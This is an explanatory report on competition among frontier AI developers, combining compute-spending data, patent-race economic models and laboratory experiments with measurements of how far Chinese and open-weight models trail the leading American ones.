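# Does a Dominant AI Developer Deter Its Rivals? How Leads Shape the Race and How Smaller Actors Compete

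## What does it mean to be ahead in AI, and what would discourage a rival?

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) compete to build the most capable general-purpose models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, which write text and software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. A few companies in the United States and China build nearly all the strongest models. When one competitor in a contest pulls far ahead, the others may quit, copy it, take bigger risks, bargain with it, or settle for competing with one another. AI complicates this because governments take part as well as firms, and because some participants believe that whoever first reaches a certain level of capability will stay ahead permanently.

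### Making a frontier model, and paying for it

A *frontier developer* is an organisation whose best AI model is among the most capable at the time. Building such a model requires researchers, data and *compute*, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Most compute comes from specialised chips.

Building an AI model starts with experiments. Researchers train many small models to learn which designs and mixtures of data work, and whether they still work at larger scale. They also use existing models to write synthetic data for new models to learn from, and train some models that no customer ever sees. Developers then begin the final training run. They first train the model on an enormous quantity of text, adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until it predicts the next word well. They then train it on examples of good answers and on tasks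 where a scoring program rewards success. A company may sell access to the finished model while keeping the parameters secret, or it may publish them, making it an *open-weight model* that anyone with enough hardware can run or modify.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses the share prospectuses of two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, to compare what each spent on research compute with the estimated cost of training the models it released. Final runs took about 23% of that spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai. An earlier estimate for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was about 10% of the $5 billion it spent on research compute in 2024. These estimates have wide error bars, and MiniMax's share falls to about 12% if one family of video models is excluded. Still, all three companies spent most of the money on finding out what to build.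 A company that learns this from a rival could avoid much of that expense, so followers would be expected to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

AI companies spend more on compute than on staff, despite paying some of the highest salaries in any industry. *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, found this at three companies. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from Epoch AI's published breakdown.

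| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Total expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Compute for research and training | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for serving customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 (with all other costs) | 48 | 72 |
| Other | – | 86 | 48 |

The column for Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, is based on a press report of its projections, which proved fairly accurate. Anthropic's prospectus later put its 2025 compute bill at $7.3 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

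The sums have since grown. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that about two-thirds of it went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that by the autumn the company had committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure. It owes much of that whether or not it uses the capacity. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that misjudging demand growth by a single year could bankrupt a company in this position, a remark repeated in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). A challenger therefore has to stake billions of dollars years before it knows whether it will catch up, which is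 why a rival's lead can discourage it.

### Leaders, followers and the tiers of 2026

The *leader* is the developer or state that is ahead. A *follower* is one that is behind, whether or not it is trying to catch up. A *second-tier developer* trains its own general-purpose models but trails the frontier by months or more. This term excludes the thousands of firms that build products on other companies' models.

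A *lead* is how far the leader is ahead, measured either in months (the time until a follower matches today's best model) or in points on a capability index (a single score that combines many tests). If progress speeds up, a follower that stays six months behind falls further behind in points. A follower can close the gap gradually or *leapfrog* the leader, which means passing it in one step, for instance with a new method that the leader lacks.

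In late 2026, the top two models on Epoch's capability index came from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Google and Meta rank behind or ahead of them depending on the measure. On Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers, Google's Gemini models held the top three places in late November and a Meta model held the fourth, according to *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家. Arena measures what users like, which is not the same as what a model can do, but its ranking is still a reason not to treat the question of who leads as settled.

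It also goes out of date quickly. In the spring, Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) described a contest between OpenAI and Anthropic, with Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI getting poor value for the billions they spent. By November, that description of the other three fit xAI, now part of SpaceX, better than it fit Google or Meta. xAI had built huge data centres and was renting capacity to Anthropic.

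The Chinese developers form the next group. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* divides them into technology giants (Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance) and start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and MiniMax are also start-ups. Most of these developers publish their best models as open weights. They trail the leaders by months on general capability, which makes them second-tier developers in the sense used here, although some do better on particular tasks. Alibaba's newest model, for example, entered Arena's top ten for building web pages. Mistral, in France, and some smaller developers elsewhere also train their own models, but they are further behind and have far less compute.

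Some of these companies invest in and supply their own rivals. Google has invested about $23 billion in Anthropic, rents it chips, sells Claude through its cloud business and offers a competing model. Amazon is in much the same position. Such an investor profits when a rival it has funded takes the lead, so falling behind hurts it less than it would hurt an independent start-up.

### Whose lead, and in which models?

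A company's lead differs from a country's lead, which is the distance between the country's best model, whoever made it, and the best model of another country. OpenAI and Anthropic can overtake each other every few months without changing the American position. A lead that drives one company out of the race may also leave its country's effort intact. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American champions with a changing group of dozens in China. If one Chinese laboratory gives up, others remain. The distinction between company and country matters less to a *middle power*, a state with real economic or military weight that cannot match the United States or China in frontier AI, because it may have only one serious developer or none.

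National leads also carry a political meaning that company leads lack. Amodei has argued for *pacing*, deliberately slowing capability progress so that safety work can keep up, but only within the margin that American companies hold over Chinese ones. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a margin would be enough and getting no clear answer. Without one, she thinks, anxiety leads observers to count energy, factories and announced ambitions in the comparison and conclude that China is catching up, even while its models stay months behind on tests of general capability.

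Published rankings are incomplete evidence of a leader's strength because they compare only released models. A developer may have a stronger model that it reserves for its own researchers or holds back for testing. This hidden lead cannot discourage rivals who do not know about it, and they cannot use the unreleased model for *distillation*, the training of one model on the outputs of a more capable one. The model can still help its developer build the next one sooner.

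### Discouragement and threats

A leader can stop a rival in two ways, and in ordinary speech "deter" covers both. The first is the *discouragement effect*, in which a follower invests less, or quits, because its chance of winning no longer justifies the cost. For example, someone who plans to open a bookshop may see a large, cheaper one across the street and put the money elsewhere, even if the big shop has done nothing to him and doesn't know he exists. The second is *deterrence by threat*, which means stopping a rival from acting by making it expect punishment or sabotage. For example, a motorist may slow down because a camera would bring a fine, even though speeding would still get him there sooner.

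A little arithmetic separates them. Let *p* be the follower's chance of winning, *V* the value of winning, *W* what it earns if it stays in and loses, and *C* the cost of competing. Leaving aside any taste for risk, and supposing that quitting earns nothing, it pays to stay in as long as

*p* × *V* + (1 − *p*) × *W* > *C*.

A growing lead discourages a follower by lowering *p*, while a threat adds an expected penalty to *C* and leaves *p* unchanged. Discouragement fades if the follower's odds improve, for example because a cheaper training method appears, whereas a threat stops working once the follower no longer believes it. People tend to forget *W*. If second place pays well enough to cover the cost, no lead will drive the follower out.

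### Is it a race?

How much second place is worth depends on what kind of race AI development is, which is disputed. The White House titled its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race" and compared the task to the space race, which had an obvious end. Vice President Vance has warned that a pause in American AI development could leave the country "enslaved" to Chinese-run AI. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, estimated the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that every month matters.

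The usual argument for the value of arriving first is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The developer with the best model does the fastest research, so it builds its next model sooner and extends its lead. On this account, the leader eventually gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals. An essay published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, applies this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. It argues that the winner's monopoly would last almost for ever and the loser's position would be fatal, so each side has a reason to launch an unsafe system before the other can. RAND, the American research organisation, has modelled the same choice as a trade-off between the perceived benefit of moving first and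 the perceived risk.

Anthropic appears to believe a commercial version of this. On Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, the company's core plan is to have AI take over AI research, and it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. The prospectus is good evidence of what a leading company expects, but a document written to sell shares cannot show that the plan will work.

Two law professors, Arbel and Tokson (2026), make the fullest opposing case in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, published by Lawfare. They argue that military AI capabilities keep accumulating, with no last step. Weapons have always spread to other states able to build them, so one side could win for good only by conquering its rival, wrecking its capacity for research or threatening it with annihilation. AI knowledge also leaks. DeepSeek released a reasoning model four months after OpenAI had shown that the approach worked,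 so a leader that speeds up may speed up its rivals too. They add that AI products have few network effects (advantages a product gains from having many users) and that customers switch easily.

They concede that some leads do last, such as those in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips. These leads depend on factories and on manufacturing skill that is hard to write down, whereas AI methods spread through papers, products and departing staff. But the contrast is weaker than it looks, because frontier AI increasingly depends on factories too. Companies would not sign compute contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars if compute spread to rivals as easily as methods do.

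Arbel and Tokson argue that even with recursive self-improvement, rivals should soon catch up once their own systems begin to improve themselves. Diminishing returns are normal in technology, they reason, and chips and electricity will limit growth. They grant that this argument fails if self-improvement yields exponential growth by itself. A follower that started the process six months late would then stay six months behind, while the gap in capability kept widening. They also argue that building a superhuman system before anyone can control it would be reckless. That may well be right, and it is a reason not to race, but it doesn't show that the first developer to build such a system would lose its lead.

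Other critics object to the idea that everyone is racing along a single track. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) holds that the United States and China are not converging on the same path to leadership. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* describes a contest over platforms and innovation in which several winners can coexist and wide adoption matters more than the best current test score. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, doubts the more basic assumption that going fast is clearly good even for a selfish competitor. In her view, the people racing may be sincere but mistaken about what winning would bring them.

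Whether a dominant developer discourages its rivals depends largely on whether the race has a finish line. If it does, second place is worth nothing, so a follower with no real chance should save its money, while one close behind has strong reason to spend more, cut corners or try to sabotage the leader. Without a finish line, a developer six months behind can still make money, and it leaves only when its income no longer covers the cost of keeping up. Beliefs about the race matter as much as the facts. Arbel and Tokson point out that each country's spending looks to the other like proof of hostile intent, so two governments convinced that they are in a race will behave as if they were, even if there is no finish line.

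## When should a large lead make rivals give up?

Economists have studied this question since about 1980 with models of patent races, in which companies pay for research and the first to make a discovery takes the patent. The models assume that each company seeks profit and correctly calculates its odds of winning. They ignore dangers that grow with speed, such as an accident that harms every competitor. These simplifications let economists solve the models exactly and see which features of a race make a follower drop out.

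### A contest for a prize of 100

Suppose two companies compete for a prize worth 100. Each chooses how much effort to supply, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, so a company that supplies 10 units out of 40 wins a quarter of the time. Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock. If a company supplies *x* units at a cost of *c* each, and its rival supplies *y*, its expected profit is

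100 × *x* / (*x* + *y*) − *c* × *x*.

One more unit of effort adds 100 × *y* / (*x* + *y*)² to the company's expected winnings, and the company keeps adding effort until this amount falls to the cost of a unit. When both companies pay 1 per unit, they stop at 25 units each. Each wins half the time and expects a profit of 25.

If the follower instead pays 3 per unit, perhaps because its chips are older, it cuts its effort to 6.25 units. The leader then has less to beat and cuts its own effort to 18.75. Total effort falls from 50 to 25, and the follower's chance of winning drops to 1/4. The follower expects winnings of 25 and spends 18.75, which leaves an expected profit of 6.25. The leader's expected profit more than doubles, to 56.25.

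In this contest, a company's expected profit equals the prize multiplied by the square of its chance of winning, so halving the follower's chance cuts its profit by three-quarters. This can keep the follower out if it must first pay a fixed entry cost, such as the price of a data centre. An equal competitor would pay up to 25 to enter, but a follower with half that chance of winning would stay out if entry cost more than 6.25.

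Now suppose that second place pays 20 and first place still pays 100. The companies are competing for the difference of 80, so both try a little less hard. The follower still wins a quarter of the time, but it collects 20 even when it loses, so its profit before the entry cost rises to 25.

| | Equal costs, winner takes all | Follower pays 3 per unit, winner takes all | Follower pays 3 per unit, second place pays 20 |
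|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's effort | 25 | 18.75 | 15 |
| Follower's effort | 25 | 6.25 | 5 |
| Follower's chance of winning | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Follower's profit before entry cost | 25 | 6.25 | 25 |

A follower is more likely to compete when second place also earns a prize than when the winner takes everything. With an entry cost of 10, the follower would stay out of the winner-takes-all contest but enter the one with a second prize, even though its odds of winning are the same in both. It would not compete very hard there, however, as total effort is only 20. A market can therefore have several competitors that put little pressure on the leader.

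### Why a tiny lead can end a race

Companies in a race can watch each other and change their minds, unlike companies in the contest, which each make a single decision. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) showed how this can make even a small lead decisive. In its model, a company's chance of making the discovery rises with experience. In most earlier models, past research had no effect on a company's current chance of success, so nobody could really be ahead.

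In this example, the patent is worth 100 and research costs 10 a month. A company that has just started has a 4% chance of making the discovery in its first month, so it spends 10 for an expected return of 4. It accepts this loss because later months will be more productive. A company researching alone would make a profit, but two companies that both stayed to the end would lose money. The race unfolds as follows if one of them starts a week early.

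1. Both companies gain experience at the same rate, so the late starter stays a week behind.
2. Each company is approaching a level of experience at which it would pay to carry on even if its rival never quit. The leader gets there a week sooner.
3. From that day the leader will not leave. The follower is still short of its own break-even level, so it would lose money by continuing, and it quits.
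4. The follower can foresee this from the beginning. Every month until then would cost it more than the month was worth, so it quits at once.

The follower leaves because it has no prospect of becoming the favourite, even though luck could have given it the patent and its chance was almost as good as the leader's. Fudenberg and his co-authors call this ε-preemption, after the mathematical symbol for an arbitrarily small quantity.

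Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, reached a similar result for a race in which the competitors take turns. The winner often behaves exactly as it would without a rival. Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, gives a textbook version. On each turn a player can stay put, take one step at a cost of 1, or take two steps at a cost of 4. The first to reach the finish wins a prize worth between 6 and 7, and the loser gets nothing. Taking two steps in one turn costs more than taking them in separate turns, so a player with no rival would take one step at a time.

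We can solve this race by working backwards from the finish. A player with one or two steps left can win on its next turn, so if both players are that close, whoever moves first wins. If the leader is two steps from the finish and the follower is three, the follower loses even if it moves first, because it can take only two steps before the leader finishes on the next turn. Any money the follower spent would be wasted, so it stays put, and the leader finishes at its own pace for a total cost of 2.

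The same reasoning applies further back. A player three or four steps away can move to within two steps of the finish, and a rival three or more steps away then gives up. Positions therefore fall into bands of one to two steps, three to four, and five to six. A player in a nearer band beats a player in a more distant one without hurrying, so a one-step lead can settle the race if it puts the leader in a nearer band. Within a band, the first to move generally wins. Beyond six steps, the prize no longer covers the cost and nobody moves.

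The leader can move slowly only because the follower expects it to speed up if chased. Suppose both players start three steps from the finish. The first mover spends 3 if its rival stays put, but it would speed up and spend 5 in all if the rival gave chase. Osborne points out that a limit on borrowing can therefore change who wins, even if the leader would never reach the limit in an unchallenged race. A leader's spare cash counts as discouragement even when it isn't spent, because the threat of spending it lowers the follower's chance of winning.

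A leader may even keep moving quickly when the race as a whole will lose it money. Suppose both players start four steps away and the first mover opens with two steps, at a cost of 4. If its rival then also takes two, the first mover must spend another 4 to finish, for a total of 8 on a prize worth less than 7. Because the first 4 is already spent, finishing still leaves it better off than giving up. A follower may therefore be wrong to expect the leader to stop once the race becomes unprofitable.

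Who gives up depends on more than distance from the finish. Vickers (1985) lists three other influences in his doctoral thesis, *Patent Races and Market Structure*, which contains the full version of this model: how much each side values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it makes progress. A competitor further from the finish can drive out a closer one if it wants the prize enough. Vickers also describes a race in which one side cares only that its rival should not win, and finds that this aim gives it some advantage. This case describes some governments better than it describes companies.

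### How a follower gets back in

A race stays competitive if the follower can leapfrog the leader. Fudenberg and his co-authors give an example in which a company must make a preliminary discovery before it can work on the patentable product. The company with less experience may be lucky and make the discovery first. It then starts work on the product while the old leader is still trying to make the discovery, and the old leader may be the one to quit.

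The value of that breakthrough depends on whether it drives the rival out. Let θ be the chance per month of completing the second stage, *V* the value of the patent, *c* the monthly cost and *r* the monthly discount rate (how much less a payment is worth if it arrives a month later). A company alone in the second stage expects (θ*V* − *c*) / (*r* + θ). If a rival is also in the second stage, the company expects (θ*V* − *c*) / (*r* + 2θ), or roughly half as much when *r* is small. In some versions of this race, the leader eventually gains enough experience that it would keep competing even if the follower overtook it. From then on, a leap by the follower would make the race closer but no longer end it, so the follower may compete for a while and then give up.

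Secrecy also helps a follower. In a third example from the same paper, each company chooses in every period whether to take zero, one or two steps, and it sees its rival's choice only afterwards. Suppose the prize is 100, taking one step costs 8 and taking two in the same period costs 20. The leader has one step left and the follower has two. If both finish in the same period, the company that has gone further wins, and if they have gone equally far, each has an even chance of winning.

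If the leader always walked, the follower would sprint and force a tie. But if the leader always sprinted, the follower would quit, and the leader could then save money by walking. Each would do worse by being predictable, so both choose partly at random. With these numbers, the leader sprints 60% of the time and the follower quits 76% of the time, so the follower's odds are poor but it sometimes stays in the race.

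A follower two steps behind, however, always quits, no matter how large the prize. It cannot close the gap with one sprint, even if the leader is walking, and by the next period the leader will have seen the sprint and can respond. Halving the delay in observing rivals also halves the gap at which a follower will still compete. As the delay approaches zero, a tiny lead again ends the race.

Unreleased AI models create a long delay of this kind, which gives followers a reason to keep going, sometimes when they would have done better to quit. Similarly, Osborne suggests that both sides may stay active in a race because a player unsure of its rival's costs may remain hopeful until it has seen enough of the rival's behaviour.

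Patents reward disclosure, but Hopenhayn and Squintani's *Preemption Games with Private Information* finds that stronger patent rights need not lead companies to disclose more. The paper studies races in which each company's progress is secret and changes at random.

A follower's prospects also depend on whether it uses the same method as the leader. Vickers considered companies whose technical uncertainties are correlated, so that if an approach fails for one, it is likely to fail for the others. As the correlation rises, fewer companies stay active. If everyone uses the same method, the company furthest along will probably finish first. A follower that bets on a different method may well fail, but its chances depend less on how far ahead the leader is.

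### Close races bring out more effort

In the races described so far, a follower mostly either competes or leaves. When luck plays a larger part, a lead discourages the follower gradually. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) combines chance with step-by-step competition. In its main model, the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap narrows.

Vickers had calculated a small race of this sort in his thesis. Each company must complete three stages. More effort raises its chance of completing the next stage soon, but the cost rises with the square of the effort, so doubling the effort quadruples the cost. The table gives the efforts he found, in units where the prize is worth 1. He put the leader's chance of winning at about 80% when it has one stage left and its rival has two. The remaining percentages follow from his figures in the same way.

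| Stages left: leader, follower | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 (level) | 0.299 | 0.299 | 50% |
| 2, 3 | 0.308 | 0.190 | 77% |
| 1, 3 | 0.170 | 0.069 | 94% |
| 2, 2 (level) | 0.359 | 0.359 | 50% |
| 1, 2 | 0.378 | 0.250 | 80% |
| 1, 1 (level) | 0.667 | 0.667 | 50% |

Two companies work hardest when they are level on the last stage. A leader two stages ahead makes less than half the effort it would make if it were one stage ahead with the same distance to go. A large lead therefore slows the leader as well as the follower, and outsiders may see less progress than in a close race.

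In this model, the follower never quits completely, because a very small effort costs almost nothing. But by Vickers's figures, it expects a profit of only about 8% of the prize when it has two stages left and the leader has one, and about 1.4% when it has three left and the leader has one. It would quit if it also faced a fixed cost larger than that profit. The compute that a frontier developer must commit to in advance is a fixed cost.

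### When the follower has more to gain

A company's incentive to invest depends on what it would gain by succeeding. A leader may gain less because it already has a profitable product, and many sales of a better one would replace sales of the old one. Economists call this cannibalisation. A follower has few sales to lose and can take customers from everyone else, so it may invest more. But a leader also has a reason to invest, because a rival that invents the better product first may take its market.

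Which motive is stronger depends on the market. Etro, in *Innovation by Leaders*, argues that if anyone can enter the race and the leader can commit to research in advance, the leader has more reason to invest than any outsider. It cannot protect its old profits by not investing, so cannibalisation stops mattering. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, reaches a different conclusion by modelling companies that build up knowledge as they work. Under some conditions, the company behind makes a special effort to catch up. That is plausible where the leader has built up enough knowledge to ease off.

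Whether a leader pulls further ahead also depends on how intensely companies compete on price. Vickers looked at a series of patents, each for a cheaper way to make the same product. Suppose the leader can make a unit for 10 and the follower for 12, and a new method lowers the cost to 9. If they compete purely on price, the cheaper producer takes the market by charging just under its rival's cost. With the new method, the follower would sell at about 10 and earn 1 per unit, while the leader could sell at about 12 and earn 3. The leader will generally pay more for the patent, so it wins one patent after another and its lead grows. Under weaker price competition, where both companies keep some of the market, the follower can have more to gain from the patent if the cost gap and the improvement are both small, in which case the lead changes hands repeatedly.

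Aghion and four co-authors developed a related idea, the *inverted U*, in *Competition and Innovation* (2005). Using data on British companies' patents, they found that innovation first rises as a market becomes more competitive and then falls. They explain this by the gap between companies. Two companies that are neck and neck have a strong reason to innovate, because pulling ahead lets them escape a price war. A laggard has less reason, because catching up would only put it into that price war. When competition is weak, making it stronger mostly spurs companies that are level. When competition is already intense, level companies innovate so quickly that they rarely stay level, and more of the economy consists of industries with a leader and a discouraged laggard.

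Unlike the follower in the contest, which was discouraged because it was unlikely to win, a follower here might well catch up but is discouraged because doing so would earn it little. If AI companies at the frontier cut prices until none makes much money, a second-tier developer may decide that the frontier is not worth reaching, even if it could get there.

### Disk drives and laboratory experiments

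Disk drives are a good test of these theories because manufacturers competed on measurable improvements and could gain customers by getting ahead. Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, found that firms trailing the leader innovated more. He controlled for technological opportunity, limits on finance, and firms joining and leaving the industry. The effect was weaker where firms made drives for their own use or where there were many entrants. In both cases, rivals have less reason to respond to one another.

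This counts against a general rule that a lead discourages followers. Being behind was associated with more innovation overall, but that does not show that the firms furthest behind tried hardest. Disk-drive firms that lost one generation of drives could also compete for the next, so winning a generation never secured the whole future of the market.

Cannibalisation seems to explain much of what happened there. Igami, an economist at Yale, modelled the industry from 1981 to 1998 and estimated that cannibalisation accounted for at least 51% of the delay between new entrants' innovations and those of established firms. The established firms had lower costs and strong reasons to innovate before the entrants did, but their lead made them cautious because they had existing products to protect.

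*Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?* (Thompson and Kuhn, 2017) covers a wider range of industries and finds that winners do more follow-on innovation than losers, and that it stays closer to the subject of the patent. Thompson and Kuhn developed a way to identify patent races, which they found are common, particularly in information technology. They isolated the effect of winning with a regression-discontinuity design, which compares cases just on either side of a dividing line. The result is compatible with Lerner's because a patent gives its owner a legal right that the loser must work around, while a firm with a slower disk drive was free to build a faster one.

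Company data rarely show what each side knew or expected, but in a laboratory an experimenter can fix the prize, the costs and the starting positions. In *Racing with uncertainty*, Zizzo (2002) used a laboratory experiment to test the multi-stage race from Harris and Vickers's 1987 paper. Level competitors invested more near the end, as predicted, but this may not have been a response to the close race, because participants in general invested more as they progressed. Most of the other predictions failed. Leaders did not invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind, investment mostly did not respond to the gap as predicted, and the race did not approach a monopoly as the gap widened. Zizzo concluded that the evidence gave the theory only limited support.

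A more recent experiment produced results closer to the theory. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) ran eight sessions in which participants each played ten races against randomly chosen, anonymous opponents. In every round, both players chose no, low or high effort, and high effort cost more than three times as much as low effort. If both made an effort, each gained an extra point of knowledge, to represent learning from a rival. Some pairs started level and others started with one player ahead, and the distance to the finish also varied.

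Players who were level made the most effort, leaders came next and followers made the least. Those who started ahead won most often. In theory, players should have wasted no effort in races with an unequal start, because a follower two steps behind should quit. They did waste some, though significantly less than in races with a level start. Their choices moved closer to the theory's predictions in the second half of the sessions, which suggests that people learn when to give up. Players also invested more after a round in which they had gained from their rival's research, so a follower that can copy part of a leader's work may keep competing for longer.

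Kassab and Xie also review other experiments. *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues, 2014) reports that fiercer competition significantly raised research spending by players who were neck and neck and lowered it among laggards, which supports the mechanism behind the inverted U. In Silipo's (2005) experiment, players could cooperate or work alone. Those who started level were more likely to cooperate, but they stopped cooperating as they neared the finish. Breitmoser and colleagues (2010) found that players reacted less to changes in costs and prizes than a perfectly calculating competitor would. A model that allowed for mistakes fitted their behaviour better.

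The experiments support the idea that falling behind tends to discourage people, but not the prediction that a follower will quit over a tiny lead. People keep competing longer than they would if they cared only about money and never miscalculated. An AI developer answers to investors, who may force it out sooner than its founders would choose, while governments can fund a losing effort for much longer.

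### Conditions for quitting and for staying

| Favours quitting | Favours staying |
|---|---|
| First place takes nearly the whole prize | Second place earns enough to cover the cost of competing |
| Staying in requires a large fixed outlay | A follower can keep going cheaply |
| Rivals see each other's progress quickly | Progress stays secret for months |
| Everyone uses the same method and gains experience at the same rate | Luck or a different method gives the follower a chance to leapfrog |
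| The leader keeps what it learns to itself | The follower can learn from the leader's research |
| The leader has money in reserve and would speed up if chased | The leader is close to the limit of what it can spend |
| One discovery settles the race | Each new generation of products reopens it |
| Companies that draw level compete away their profits | Several companies at the frontier can all make money |
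| The leader values winning more than the follower does | The leader holds back to protect its existing products |

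## How large are the leads in AI, and how long do they last?

OpenAI has come closer to lasting dominance than any other AI developer. Its GPT-4 had the highest score on a broad index of capability for 352 days from March 2023. OpenAI may already have been ahead before then, but the index does not cover models released before 2023. As of June 2026, no model had led for even 100 days since GPT-4 lost first place.

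### Turnover at the top

These figures come from the Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI computes from more than 50 tests of skills such as mathematics and programming. Few models take every test, so Epoch AI uses a statistical model to estimate each test's difficulty and each AI model's ability together, which allows comparisons between models that took different tests. GPT-4 scores about 126, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150.

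Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. It was the first of 17 models to lead the index between then and June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. The longest leads were:

| Model | Developer | Reached the top | Days at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 352 |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | 98 |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | September 2024 | 96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | 84 |
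| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 61 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | June 2025 | 58 |

The seven-week figure is for individual models, and a company can replace its own leading model. When o1 replaced o1-mini, for example, OpenAI kept the lead, which lasted 194 days across the two models. On the June 2026 scores, OpenAI also held the lead without a break from 11 December 2025, with GPT-5.2 Pro and then three successors. The leading company therefore changes less often than the seven-week figure suggests, but the leader is rarely far ahead. When GPT-5.5 Pro came out in April 2026, it scored about five points above Anthropic's best model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 nearly closed that gap 47 days later.

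When leads are this small, later revisions to the scores can change who was ahead. In June, the news site ProPakistani reported that Fable 5 had taken first place by one point, 161 to 160. But Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as new results arrive, and its later figures put GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 161.3 to 161.0. The scores from late May show Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro leading for two weeks early in 2026, but the June scores do not. Epoch AI counts any increase in the top score as a new lead, even though the margin of error on a single score is several points. Several leads would last moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

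Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests, provides more recent rankings. Its *Intelligence Index* ranked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 first in April 2026. Anthropic led three later rankings, with Claude Opus 5 in July, Claude Fable 5.1 in September (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and Claude Fable 5.2 in November. Rivals may have caught up between those dates, but Anthropic seems to have been ahead overall in the second half of the year, as OpenAI was in the first.

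### How many months behind are the followers?

Analysts measure a lag in months by counting from the date when the world's best model first surpassed the follower's current model. On 28 May 2026, for example, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, with 151.6 points on the Capabilities Index. The frontier had passed that score on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5. By this measure, Kimi K2.6 was a little over six months behind.

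Epoch AI repeated the exercise for every day from January to late May 2026 and averaged the results. If a follower must score strictly higher than an older model to count as having caught up, the average lag is six months. Epoch AI's main estimate is four months, based on a looser criterion. It recalculates the scores many times from random resamples of the test results, and counts a follower as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples.

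The stricter figure is probably the better estimate of how far followers typically trail the leader, because noise in the scores makes a follower look closer under the looser test. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

Other estimates cover different models, periods and skills. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has looked at cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The most recent figures are in a late November 2026 Tom's Hardware article, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

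| Comparison | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model and best model overall (Epoch AI) | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| The same (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Best Chinese and best American model (Epoch AI) | From 2023, before any Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
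| Open-weight models on cyber tasks (UK AI Security Institute) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 (attributed to Epoch AI by Tom's Hardware) | Autumn 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Chinese and Western models (Tom's Hardware) | Late November 2026 | Up to 9 months |

The 14-month lag in the third row dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. In that comparison, two models count as equal if their scores are within one point. By the same rule, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max was about five months behind the American frontier when it came out in May 2026. The Chinese lag is similar to the open-weight lag because most leading Chinese models are open-weight. They are still separate measures, since Qwen3.7-Max is closed and American developers such as Meta have published open-weight models.

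No company has dominated AI for long, but the United States dominated throughout the period that Epoch AI studied, with a lead over China that never fell below four months.

The size of a lag also depends on when it is measured, because a follower's lag grows by a day every day until it releases something better, then falls suddenly. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the blogger yaroslavvb measures the lag at the moment of release, using scores from Artificial Analysis. The longest lag measured this way was almost 10 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, and the shortest was 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro. An average over every day is higher because it includes the time between releases.

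The choice of index can matter even more, and sound calculations about the same model can put China either three or seven months behind. By yaroslavvb's calculation, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was level with GPT-5.4 in June 2026, which put it 3.4 months behind. On the Capabilities Index, it scored 152.7 that month, still below Gemini 3 Pro from the previous November, which put it about seven months behind.

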